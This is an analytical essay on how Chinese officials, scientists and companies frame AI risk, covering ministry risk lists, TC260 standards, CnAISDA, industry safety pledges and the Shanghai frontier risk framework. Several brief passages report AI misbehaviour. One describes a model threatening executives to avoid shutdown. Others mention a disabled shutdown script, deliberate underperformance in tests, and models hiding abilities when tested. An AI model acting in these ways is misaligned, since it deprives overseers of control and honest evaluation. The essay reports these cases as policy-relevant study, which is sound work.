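Sacks agrees that political control is central, but rejects the idea that American researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Party. She argues that several concerns coexist and that the authorities often regulate in response to events at home. For example, protests by taxi drivers caught the leadership's attention after Baidu introduced driverless taxis in Wuhan. Tse similarly told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised".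 Sacks's account explains the range of Chinese texts better than any that reduces them to one motive. It is weaker on catastrophic risk, because her best evidence there comes from non-binding documents and most of her evidence of enforcement concerns other harms.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

The essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is a good test of these positions because it lists political and technical dangers together. It appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the CAC. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the opening, which reviews Xi's guidance before listing any dangers. Under that guidance, innovation is to be the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement".

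Chen lists political security first. He notes that AI products in China have more than 500 million users, and warns that "hostile forces" can cheaply produce rumours, fake videos and armies of automated accounts to wage "cognitive warfare". Next he lists automated hacking, for which he names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, followed by foreign espionage and leaks by Chinese users who enter sensitive data into foreign AI products. He then accuses certain countries of using "national security" as an excuse to monopolise technology. His fifth risk covers opaque algorithms, poisoned data, bias, and laws that lag behind the technology, and his sixth is AI in warfare.

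Loss of control is not one of the six. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) concludes that Chen sees AI risk mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry between states. In comments to the New York Times that appear in World Journal's *中國國安部長警告* (2026), Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, reads the essay as a red line drawn before talks with the United States. On his reading, Beijing treats AI safety as a contest and will not trade political security for an international agreement.

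Gao may be right about Beijing's negotiating position, but the essay is uncertain evidence for it. Chen runs an intelligence service, and any country's intelligence chief would probably put hostile propaganda, hacking and spies near the top of his list. World Journal is also wrong to call the essay Beijing's highest-level account of AI risks so far, since Xi outranks Chen and had spoken about loss of control in July. Wang's list from twelve days earlier looks quite different from Chen's.

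| Place in list | Wang Lihong, CAC | Chen Yixin, Ministry of State Security |
|---|---|---|
| First | Technical flaws that make AI unreliable | Threats to political security |
| Second | Leaps in ability, including extreme loss of control | Automated cyberattacks |
| Third | New dangers from AI agents | Espionage and leaks |
| Fourth | Misuse, including harmful content and risky biology | Foreign monopoly of technology |
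| Fifth | "Technological hegemony" | Disruption of social governance |
| Sixth | None | Changes in warfare |

Wang mentions illegal and harmful content only under the fourth heading, although the CAC is China's chief censor. A reader who knew only Chen's account would probably side with Colville, while one who knew only Wang's might side with Singer. This difference is what we would expect if Sacks is right, since each official stresses the dangers that their office has to handle. Wang's bureau deals with cybersecurity, and another part of the CAC might have put content first.

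Both lists include dangers that foreign researchers would recognise. Chen's worry about models that find software flaws and link them into complete attacks closely resembles Western concern about the same models, except that he sees China as the target. His proposed remedies, as reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026), are just as mixed: Party leadership, early warning, a platform for supervising AI, regular safety guidance for companies, research into Chinese chips, and international cooperation.

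### "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security"

Chen, Wang and TC260 all count foreign restrictions on technology as an AI risk. This follows from a slogan in Chinese debates about AI, 不发展是最大的不安全 ("failing to develop is the greatest threat to security"), though an English-speaking reader may find it odd to see such restrictions in a list of safety problems.

The slogan depends on the breadth of *anquan*, which covers a country's protection from foreign pressure as well as the prevention of accidents. The claim would make little sense if the word meant only accident prevention, because a country with no AI would have no AI accidents. But a China without advanced AI would depend on foreign suppliers, and its networks would be exposed to models like those Chen names, so slow progress is itself dangerous in this broader sense.

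Officials can use the same idea to justify safety work. A June 2026 People's Daily article is headlined "Escorting high-quality AI development with high-level security", which suggests that precautions deserve support because they let development continue. TC260 writes that promoting innovation is the "first priority" (第一要务), though the same sentence gives development and security equal weight. It wants regulators to tolerate mistakes in controlled trials but act promptly when a risk threatens the public, national security or human survival.

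Lee's tension between control and speed is therefore part of the official doctrine. An official who believes the slogan can accept a test that delays one product by a month, but would find it much harder to accept a general slowdown, which counts as a loss of security under the slogan. The slogan does not settle what should happen if fast development led to loss of control. TC260's exception for human survival suggests an answer, but it does not specify how great the danger would have to be or who would order a halt.

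### What the binding and voluntary texts support

The compulsory tests support an important part of Colville's argument. Before a chatbot reaches the public, the Chinese state mainly checks whether its answers are politically acceptable, though it also checks for ordinary harms such as discrimination and false information. An analyst who cites the filing system as proof that China already screens models for catastrophic risk misreads the standard.

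Officials' talk of loss of control is also more than a cover for censorship. In a document for Chinese developers, TC260 wrote about a disabled shutdown script and a model that deliberately does badly in a test, neither of which has anything to do with forbidden opinions. Wang also raised loss of control at a domestic press conference. These statements are good evidence that people inside the regulatory system take the problem seriously, but weaker evidence that the leadership would make large sacrifices to prevent it.

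The framework containing these warnings may be voluntary partly because regulators do not know how to turn them into binding rules. Testers can easily check whether a chatbot criticises the Party, but they have no equally reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, particularly if it behaves differently when it detects a test. Regulators may also want to avoid burdening companies that are trying to catch up with American rivals. Either reason would lead to a voluntary framework, so we cannot infer from it how worried regulators are.

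Voluntary texts can become compulsory in practice. The chatbot standard began as a TC260 technical document in February 2024, and within two years it had become a national standard for companies to meet. The CAC already examines models before release and can refuse a filing, so it could add tests for dangerous abilities without building a new system. It would, however, need different experts from those who write test questions on political topics such as Taiwan.

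The mandatory standard for agents will be the first good test of whether this happens. If it requires developers to prove that people can interrupt an agent, and testers to look for deception, Sheehan's partial convergence will have reached binding rules. Colville's account will still describe what China enforces if the standard covers only passwords, data leaks and unlawful output, regardless of how many warnings about runaway AI TC260 has published.

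## Scientists and policy advisers: how far they speak for the state

In his July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University named misuse, loss of control and damage to society as the main risks of AI, and called loss of control the most concerning. According to the translation in Pekingnology (2026), he also said people must avoid a stage at which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers.

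Xue is a professor, and his statements don't commit any ministry. But he advises the State Council, and he chaired the science ministry's expert committee that wrote in 2021 that AI must always be under human control. He was speaking to the Party's main newspaper, and he praised Xi's "vision and foresight" and said that no other country guided AI as actively as China. A professor giving a purely private opinion would not have had that platform or the same need to praise. Analysts can reasonably take his warning as a view that an influential adviser wants to promote and that the authorities are willing to print.

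### From a scholar's idea to a regulation

Chinese ministries take many of their ideas about AI from people outside government. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes the process as a funnel with four layers, although ideas can also move back up.

| Layer | What happens there | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world conditions | An event such as the release of ChatGPT creates a problem | Rules with an unacceptable economic or political cost |
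| Xi and Party ideology | The leadership's outlook defines the problem | Solutions that contradict Xi's stated wishes |
| The "world of ideas" | Scholars, scientists, journalists and companies argue over solutions | Proposals that lose the argument or are too sensitive to make |
| Party and state bureaucracies | Agencies compete, draft rules and recruit co-signatories | Proposals that no strong agency adopts |

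Sheehan describes ministries that constantly push their own policies. He does not say what the bureaucracy removes, but a proposal without a sponsor presumably goes no further. He also thinks foreigners exaggerate Xi's role. Xi could dictate AI rules, as he has done with private tutoring, but state media had not described him as directing the early AI regulations, and the rules lacked the uncompromising style of his interventions.

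Outsiders have influenced particular clauses in China's AI regulations. The 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms began as an attempt to control online news, but came to include protections for workers after academics and journalists documented how algorithms put food couriers in danger. Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a milder name for deepfakes, and the CAC used the term in its 2022 regulation. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that everything a chatbot produced should be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. Scholars and companies debated the draft in public, and the agency issued a much less restrictive version that July.

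These rules all dealt with products that the CAC already wanted to control. Experts who warn about catastrophe have not had that advantage. Xi called for "controllable" AI as early as 2018, three years before Xue's committee published its norm on human control, but regulators have not yet turned either into a test that every frontier model must pass. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, suggest that a major accident could quickly shift officials' attention from promoting AI to managing its risks. In Sheehan's terms, the accident would be the event that usually starts the process.

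### What leading scientists have said and signed

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists Gao Wen last of its seven authors. It traces the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "autonomous consciousness" that people cannot control. The paper proposes assessing an AGI by its capabilities, motives and behaviour, giving it human values, and training more researchers in the field. These proposals prepare for AGI rather than call for a halt to its development. The paper appeared in a group of strategic studies on the *anquan* and *zizhu kekong* development of AI, a heading that covered both uncontrollable machines and independence from foreign technology.

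Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds the paper muddled. The paper uses "consciousness" in one place for something like the human ability to learn quickly, and elsewhere for a quality that lets AI evade control. It calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AI human values, then says this would be extremely difficult. The paper is good evidence that senior scientists thought AGI risk was a respectable subject in 2021, but it does not set out a position that officials could have adopted.

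Huang Tiejun, another co-author, ran the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, at the time. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In mid-2025 he said the right response to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, meaning faster work on defences. Yet BAAI has produced little safety research, according to Logogram.

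Andrew Yao, the computer scientist whom Xi praised in a public letter, has been blunter. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) reports that in June 2025 he described a model that sent threatening emails to executives to stop them shutting it down. A year later, he named misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks of frontier AI, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, 2026).

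Yao is also one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him as a signatory at the first three meetings, in Oxford in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. Xue signed two of the three statements. In Oxford, the signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing, they proposed "red lines" against AI that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice signatories asked states to prepare for emergencies and support research into verifying safety claims. The scientists met again in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss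 AI whose goals diverge from human ones, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

The signatories negotiated these texts together, so analysts cannot attribute any single phrase to a particular Chinese scientist. Some of the ideas did come from the Chinese side, however. Xue led the drafting of a Chinese report on AI safety as a global public good, published in July 2024, two months before the Venice statement.

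Zhang Ya-Qin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, signed the Beijing statement. In 2023 he had compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best if humankind had never discovered uranium and radium. Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected this remark with many others in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. They say they searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common such views are. They also confuse scientists' statements with the state's. In their discussion, they attribute a warning about AI that can "self-replicate or self-modify" to top Chinese scientists, but the words come from a TC260 document.

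Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences uses different language on different occasions. In 2023 he signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being*. It refers to "building a community with a shared future for humankind", one of Xi's diplomatic slogans, and criticises "technological blockades". Three months later Zeng told a *People's Daily* commentator why safety should come first in work on superintelligence. China Daily published excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026) under the words "Better slow than sorry", with a notice that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

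Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which he calls the "AI-45° Law" after the diagonal line they would trace on a graph. His lab does some of China's best work on dangerous capabilities and has published a framework for managing frontier risks. Logogram is less impressed by SafeWork-R1, a model Zhou has presented as safe by design, because its training differs little from standard methods.

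In 2025 Thomas Mahnken, an American defence expert, told Congress he suspected that there was "no parallel conversation" about AI risks in China. Others suspect that Chinese scientists who speak about these risks do so mainly to lull foreigners into slowing down. Logogram answers that many of the speeches were in Chinese, at domestic events, and were not promoted in English. That is convincing for those speeches, but less so for IDAIS statements or briefings at the United Nations. Logogram also allows that some experts may talk about AI safety mostly out of vanity, to join a global circle of farsighted scientists.

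### Sceptics and surveys

The most prominent warnings come from a small group, and many Chinese experts have other concerns. Fu's survey of AI scepticism, which the Jamestown Foundation published in November 2025, mostly covers waste, hype, unemployment and disappointing growth. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that enthusiasts generalise from isolated successes. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI programme, calls the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". The economist Wu Xiaoying sees heavy investment in AI but no matching rise in productivity across the economy.

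Few of Fu's sceptics address loss of control. Those who doubt that today's models will become useful have little reason to fear that the same models will soon escape human control. Their doubts may partly explain why warnings like Yao's have not led to stricter rules.

Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, fits neither group neatly. In 2022 he said that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks behave unpredictably, which he considered an immediate worry. At the time he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, but he has since warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress safety.

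Surveys of Chinese researchers are few and old. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (April 2023), by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reported that 90.81 per cent of respondents wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in public services. Support was 81.43 per cent among researchers on large models, whose work the framework would restrict, and 93.22 per cent among other AI professionals. Zeng directs the centre, and people who answer its questionnaires may be more concerned about AI safety than most. Support for a mandatory framework is also a much weaker position than support for a pause.

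Fu claims that scepticism about large models is the "prevailing consensus" among Chinese experts, citing a survey from March 2023 (Zeng and Sun, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*). The survey cannot support a claim about expert opinion on today's models. It predates China's first chatbots, as Fu concedes, and it was about AI on a par with human intelligence. A researcher could oppose building that while thinking highly of language models.

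### CnAISDA: an institute in name

The scientists' main institutional success is CnAISDA, which they launched in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in 2023. Those institutes had formed an international network without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) concluded just before the summit that China wanted to use the new body to gain a place in international discussions of AI safety.

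During 2024, several organisations in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be bidding to become China's national AI safety institute, and new websites purported to represent such an institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June and later led a body called Beijing-AISI, which serves the city rather than the country. The government avoided choosing between the bidders by combining existing institutions.

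Singer and colleagues found that the result shared little with the British institute except its focus on catastrophic risk. In a later AI Frontiers article, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, they give much the same account.

| | British institute | CnAISDA in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government organisation | Network of universities, laboratories and think tanks |
| Resources | £50 million a year and over 100 staff at its founding | No dedicated staff or budget |
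| Testing of models | Carries out its own tests | Leaves testing to its members |
| Tie to the government | Part of the government | Official support, but an unclear relationship |

Fu Ying wrote that CnAISDA had government support, and Singer and colleagues guessed that this support came from the NDRC, China's economic planning agency. AI Frontiers later reported that an NDRC official had publicly confirmed the backing. The confirmation gives CnAISDA more official standing than a purely academic group, but backing does not by itself give it authority over companies. Neither account describes any power to inspect a company's model or delay its release.

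The label "China's AI safety institute" can therefore make readers think that a government agency checks Chinese models for catastrophic risks. It can also make readers who learn that CnAISDA runs no tests think that nobody in China does, although three of its members (BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the think tank CAICT) evaluate models themselves. Some of their tests cover political content, and others cover risks such as a model helping users make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

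According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA is more of an "engagement platform" than the "AI safety supervision and regulation system" that the Third Plenum had promised seven months earlier. The label also makes it easy to mistake one for the other.

CnAISDA's founding document differs slightly between English and Chinese. In English, its drafters want to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In Chinese, they ask only for early warnings (预警) about such systems. The English version is firmer, because a threshold could be measured and enforced. But both versions mention existential risk, which counts against the idea that the drafters added it to please a Western audience.

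By July 2026 CnAISDA's public work still looked much the same. It held a closed-door discussion in Shanghai for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. In its account, the Tsinghua institute describes CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with safety institutes abroad. Researchers from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab presented the work on evaluation, so the technical expertise still belonged to CnAISDA's members.

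Singer and colleagues think that CnAISDA's founders genuinely fear catastrophe, but that the government backed them mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. This explanation seems the most likely because the institute has eminent leaders and an English website but no staff. CnAISDA is therefore better evidence that Beijing will discuss catastrophic risk than that it will constrain its own companies.

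CnAISDA does not handle all expert contact with foreigners. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that Concordia AI briefed staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 on international cooperation and the risks of advanced AI. Concordia is not part of the government, so the visit was not an official approach.

### What scientists may say

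*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Yaqiu Wang, 2026) reports that the authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, and suspended her social media account, while state media attacked her. She had criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019, and more recently warned that a national online identity system would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. Censors have also removed articles about whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world. Yao, who works at the same university, has spoken publicly about the elimination of humanity, yet he has kept his positions, and Xi has praised him.

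Lao criticised the state's use of AI, while Yao warned that AI might harm everyone. Technical risk is a permitted subject, so a scientist does not necessarily need courage to raise it. A scientist who never mentions surveillance may approve of it, have no interest in it, or be avoiding the subject because of what happened to Lao.

Students at elite Chinese universities polled in 2024 were optimistic about AI and ranked it lowest among possible existential threats, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*. Another account of the *Survey* shows that when asked about particular dangers of AI, they worried most about surveillance. Students are not AI researchers, but their answers suggest that people may worry about surveillance even when public debate leaves it out.

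Scientists' agreement with the state is also hard to interpret. In April 2026, 16 scientific societies called security the "baseline requirement" for AI research and condemned "technological hegemony", according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. The societies belong to an official association that had just joined a boycott of an AI conference over American sanctions, so their members may have been sincerely angry. But Chen Yixin used the same words about security in his September essay, and an outsider cannot tell how many of the scientists would have chosen those words themselves.

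Wang concludes that the quiet in China's AI debate reflects "control, not consent", but Sheehan's account suggests that experts, at least, have real latitude. In 2023 he found the debate over AI regulation "unusually lively and open", perhaps because the questions were new and technical and the ministries had few entrenched interests to defend. Experts also contradict one another too often to all be reciting an agreed line. Huang signed a call for a pause, and Fu's sceptics questioned a national priority in print. In April 2025 one of those sceptics, Sun Weimin, said that large models were overhyped, although he was the CAC's chief engineer.

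Some of this disagreement is less politically risky than it looks. In July 2025, Xi himself asked whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. When a newspaper quoted an economist in late August on wasteful local investment, the economist was therefore repeating Xi's complaint. Sun made his remark three months before Xi spoke, so it is better evidence that experts have some freedom to disagree.

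Wang and Sheehan also largely describe different people. Wang writes about citizens, who have no independent unions, campaign groups or lawyers to press their case, while Sheehan writes about experts whom officials consult on the details of a rule. These experts can argue freely over how dangerous a model is, but they cannot openly question whether the Party should be the one to control it.

Even on a permitted subject, an adviser may leave a question unanswered. In his July interview, Xue mentioned that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause AI development. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue described the danger of AI that improves itself but did not say yes or no. He may have been undecided, or unwilling to take a position before the government did.

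## AI companies: what they say, sign and publish

Xue only gives advice, so he could leave the question of a pause open, but companies answer it in practice every time they decide whether to release a model. Their views differ from the government's and from one another's. Foreign readers can easily miss this because state bodies organise much of what Chinese companies sign. China Daily's coverage of the 2026 International AI Safety Report put the safety promises of 17 companies and TC260's framework in the same sentence, under the heading "Framework highlighted".

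Ownership also makes it harder to separate company from state. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside fundraising, completed in June 2026. A state fund for the AI industry contributed 1 billion, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, 20 billion and Tencent 10 billion, according to a Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026). *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) calls DeepSeek "partially state-owned" and says that investors expect the state to guarantee its success. But Liang reportedly told investors that the government would not give DeepSeek a cent if it failed. The state fund supplied only about 2 per cent of the money, so it probably can't direct DeepSeek's research, although the Party has other ways to put pressure on a company.

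### Executives on AGI and its dangers

Liang was speaking at a closed meeting in May 2026, and a transcript spread online in late July. Fan and Li (2026) write in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, but their sources said that DeepSeek suspended a second fundraising round partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang. That makes the transcript more credible, since he could have denied a forgery. In the transcript, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang also said that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", an admission he is unlikely to have planned for a foreign audience.

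Liang called AGI the company's "main quest". He thinks the main unsolved problem is learning, because today's models depend on prepared data and an AGI would have to keep acquiring knowledge by itself. He admitted that his team did not yet know how to do this. He argued that once AI research runs on "self-iteration", the resulting systems will solve robotics too. He also expected to keep DeepSeek's most advanced models open source, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

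ChinaTalk noticed that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. The omission is striking because Liang described AI that improves itself and expected to keep releasing open models. But he was there to raise money, and his investors asked most often about training models on Chinese chips. The text that *Sinocism* translated is also an edited transcript of "more than three hours" of discussion, so it may leave something out. We can reasonably infer that neither Liang nor his investors thought these dangers mattered much to the deal, but not that DeepSeek ignores them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence but has not published the results.

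Other companies discuss AGI openly. In January 2026 Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Tsinghua University hosted a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. The speakers included Zhipu's founder, the chief executive of Moonshot and the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, says Moonshot's stated goals are AGI and globalisation. In an interview for Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, he calls himself an outlier for believing that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people think.

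Chorzempa adds that these companies see themselves as fast followers who expect American laboratories to solve the hard problems of alignment and security, and who plan to build on the results. This would explain how a company could sincerely pursue AGI while publishing little about its dangers. The strategy depends on those laboratories finding solutions in time and sharing them.

Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society got a different impression of the companies' ambitions when he visited Shanghai in July 2026. He found that Chinese developers define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. They generally saw safety as complying with government rules, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Graylin doesn't name most of the people he spoke to, so readers can't tell which companies his description fits. It doesn't fit Liang's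 single-minded pursuit of AGI, but Liang doesn't mention AGI's dangers, which is consistent with what Graylin heard about safety.

### What the companies signed

The best-known international promises are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The companies agreed to publish frameworks for measuring severe risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft*. The frameworks were supposed to set "red lines" for dangerous capabilities and explain what a company would do if a model crossed one. SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit* reported that companies promised to shut down their systems in the most serious cases.

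Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer 2025), Singer writes that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies and that their absence did not necessarily mean they weren't interested. Because the organisers had approached others, a lack of invitations can't explain why all of them stayed away.

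Zhipu signed but did not publish a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published one by December 2025, and none is Chinese. AI Frontiers wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Western companies have also weakened their promises. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks, urged Anthropic to reverse a retreat from its commitments to pause development.

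In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance is an industry body guided by the industry ministry, and the ministry's think tank, CAICT, announced the pledge. The signatories included Alibaba, Zhipu, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and a ByteDance subsidiary, but not Moonshot. DeepSeek also signed, but the English list calls it "DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name, so a search for "DeepSeek" will miss it.

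| Clause | What a company promises | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I. Organisation | Appoint a safety leader and team, set "realistic" risk baselines, take precautions with open-source models and manage risks from development to deployment | How strict the baselines must be and what happens if a model exceeds them |
| II. Testing | Have specialists attack and test models before each release or update | Whether to test for help with weapons, deception or escape from control |
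| III. Data | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and protect privacy and business secrets | How to deal with dangers that do not come from data |
| IV. Infrastructure | Test hardware and software for weaknesses and prepare for security incidents | What to do if the model itself causes the incident |
| V. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and explain a model's abilities, limits and potential risks | Whether to publish test results |
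| VI. Research | Study the risks of new applications, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and share the findings | How much research to do and by when |

For large models, the second clause gives priority to reasoning and to performance in fields such as education, health care and finance. A company could satisfy it by checking that a medical chatbot gives reliable advice. Zhang and colleagues quote the pledge as also promising "alignment checks", but that phrase does not appear in the alliance's English text.

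Singer bases the claim of a "surprising consensus" on similarities between the pledge and the Seoul commitments, which share some wording and both promise tests by specialists, transparency and internal safety organisations. Singer argues that China often prepares to join an international effort by launching its own version in the Party's language. For example, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative came out two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. One reason Singer gives for taking the pledge seriously is that an earlier pledge, which the alliance drew up in 2019 and 2020, helped lay the foundations for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

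He acknowledges an important difference: the Chinese pledge contains no red lines. He thinks this is because the government wanted to show it was embracing AI, and strict limits might have reminded companies of its earlier crackdown on the technology industry. That may be right, but the Chinese pledge doesn't require companies to say when they would stop, which is the hardest promise for them to keep.

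The China Media Project objects that ten of the signatories also contributed to the content standard for chatbots. This matters most for the pledge's second clause, because the standard requires its own form of "red-teaming", the practice of attacking a model to find its faults. A company could therefore count its tests for forbidden political answers towards the pledge. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, yet the China Media Project's researcher got an answer from its chatbot that there was "no such thing as a 'democratization process' in Taiwan". We can't tell from Zhipu's signature how much of its testing goes beyond political content.

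The sixth clause is Singer's best textual evidence for concern about loss of control, because "uncontrollable elements" in agents have little to do with censorship. But the phrase is missing from the revised version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (July 2025). CAICT presented the revision as adding work on frontier risks. The revision does ask companies to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and "high-risk scenarios", and a seventh clause promises international cooperation. But it deals more directly with people who misuse AI and no longer mentions systems that people cannot control. The drafters may only have wanted a shorter clause, so the omission is weak evidence that companies had become less worried.

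The preamble also differs slightly between the two languages. The Chinese version says that self-discipline is important for gaining "society's trust" (社会信任), while the English says "the trust of the international community". Zhang and colleagues report that five new companies signed the revised version. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was not among the signatories, but nothing in the new text cancels the commitments it made in 2024.

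A company's signature is also uncertain evidence of its executives' views. Chinese companies depend on the industry ministry's goodwill, and an executive might sign a vague pledge from the ministry's alliance only because refusing would attract attention. The alliance has since organised another set of commitments on AI agents, which 13 companies signed, according to Concordia AI.

### What they publish about their tests

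Publishing test results is riskier for a company than signing a pledge, because outsiders can criticise the methods and rivals can exploit the weaknesses. By Concordia AI's count, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations. The count does not distinguish companies that test in private from those that don't test at all. METR's list can't be used to update the figure, because METR looked for policies rather than results.

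Companies that say nothing in public may still report to the government. Under the 2023 regulation on generative AI, providers that detect illegal content or misuse must stop it promptly and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the institute found that such rules make Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some measures. But a duty to report illegal output gives a company little reason to check whether its models hide their abilities, and foreigners can't read the reports.

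Chinese companies' silence about frontier risks is therefore fair evidence that they feel little pressure to reassure the public. It is weaker evidence about what they test, and weaker still about what their researchers believe. What Western companies publish also depends partly on legal pressure. The Future of Life Institute observed in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

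Other organisations fill some of the gap by testing Chinese models. In July 2025 CAICT released an assessment of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, and its concerns included how often people without expertise could obtain complete attack code. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT has run other revealing tests but anonymises most of the results it reports. The results show that Chinese models have serious weaknesses, but often not which company should fix them.

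Concordia AI has tested models from 15 developers worldwide for cyber offence, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it argues that companies' own assessments follow no common standard and that nobody verifies them independently. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These results describe how models behave, so they cannot show whether a developer had already found the same problems.

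### The Shanghai framework

The fullest Chinese counterpart to the frameworks promised in Seoul comes from outside the main companies. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a model for other developers. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, developers predict a model's abilities before training it, test it before release and keep monitoring it afterwards. If the model approaches a "yellow line", they add safeguards and oversight before going further. If it crosses a "red line", they may have to restrict its development or release.

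The framework sets thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. One red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework lists standard tests of biological knowledge that can help detect this. Someone still has to decide which scores put a model over the line, but the framework is much more specific than the industry pledge. The two organisations also published tests of Chinese and foreign models, and the lab used software from the British government's AI safety institute to run them, according to AI Frontiers. The choice of software suggests that Chinese and Western evaluators share methods as well as vocabulary.

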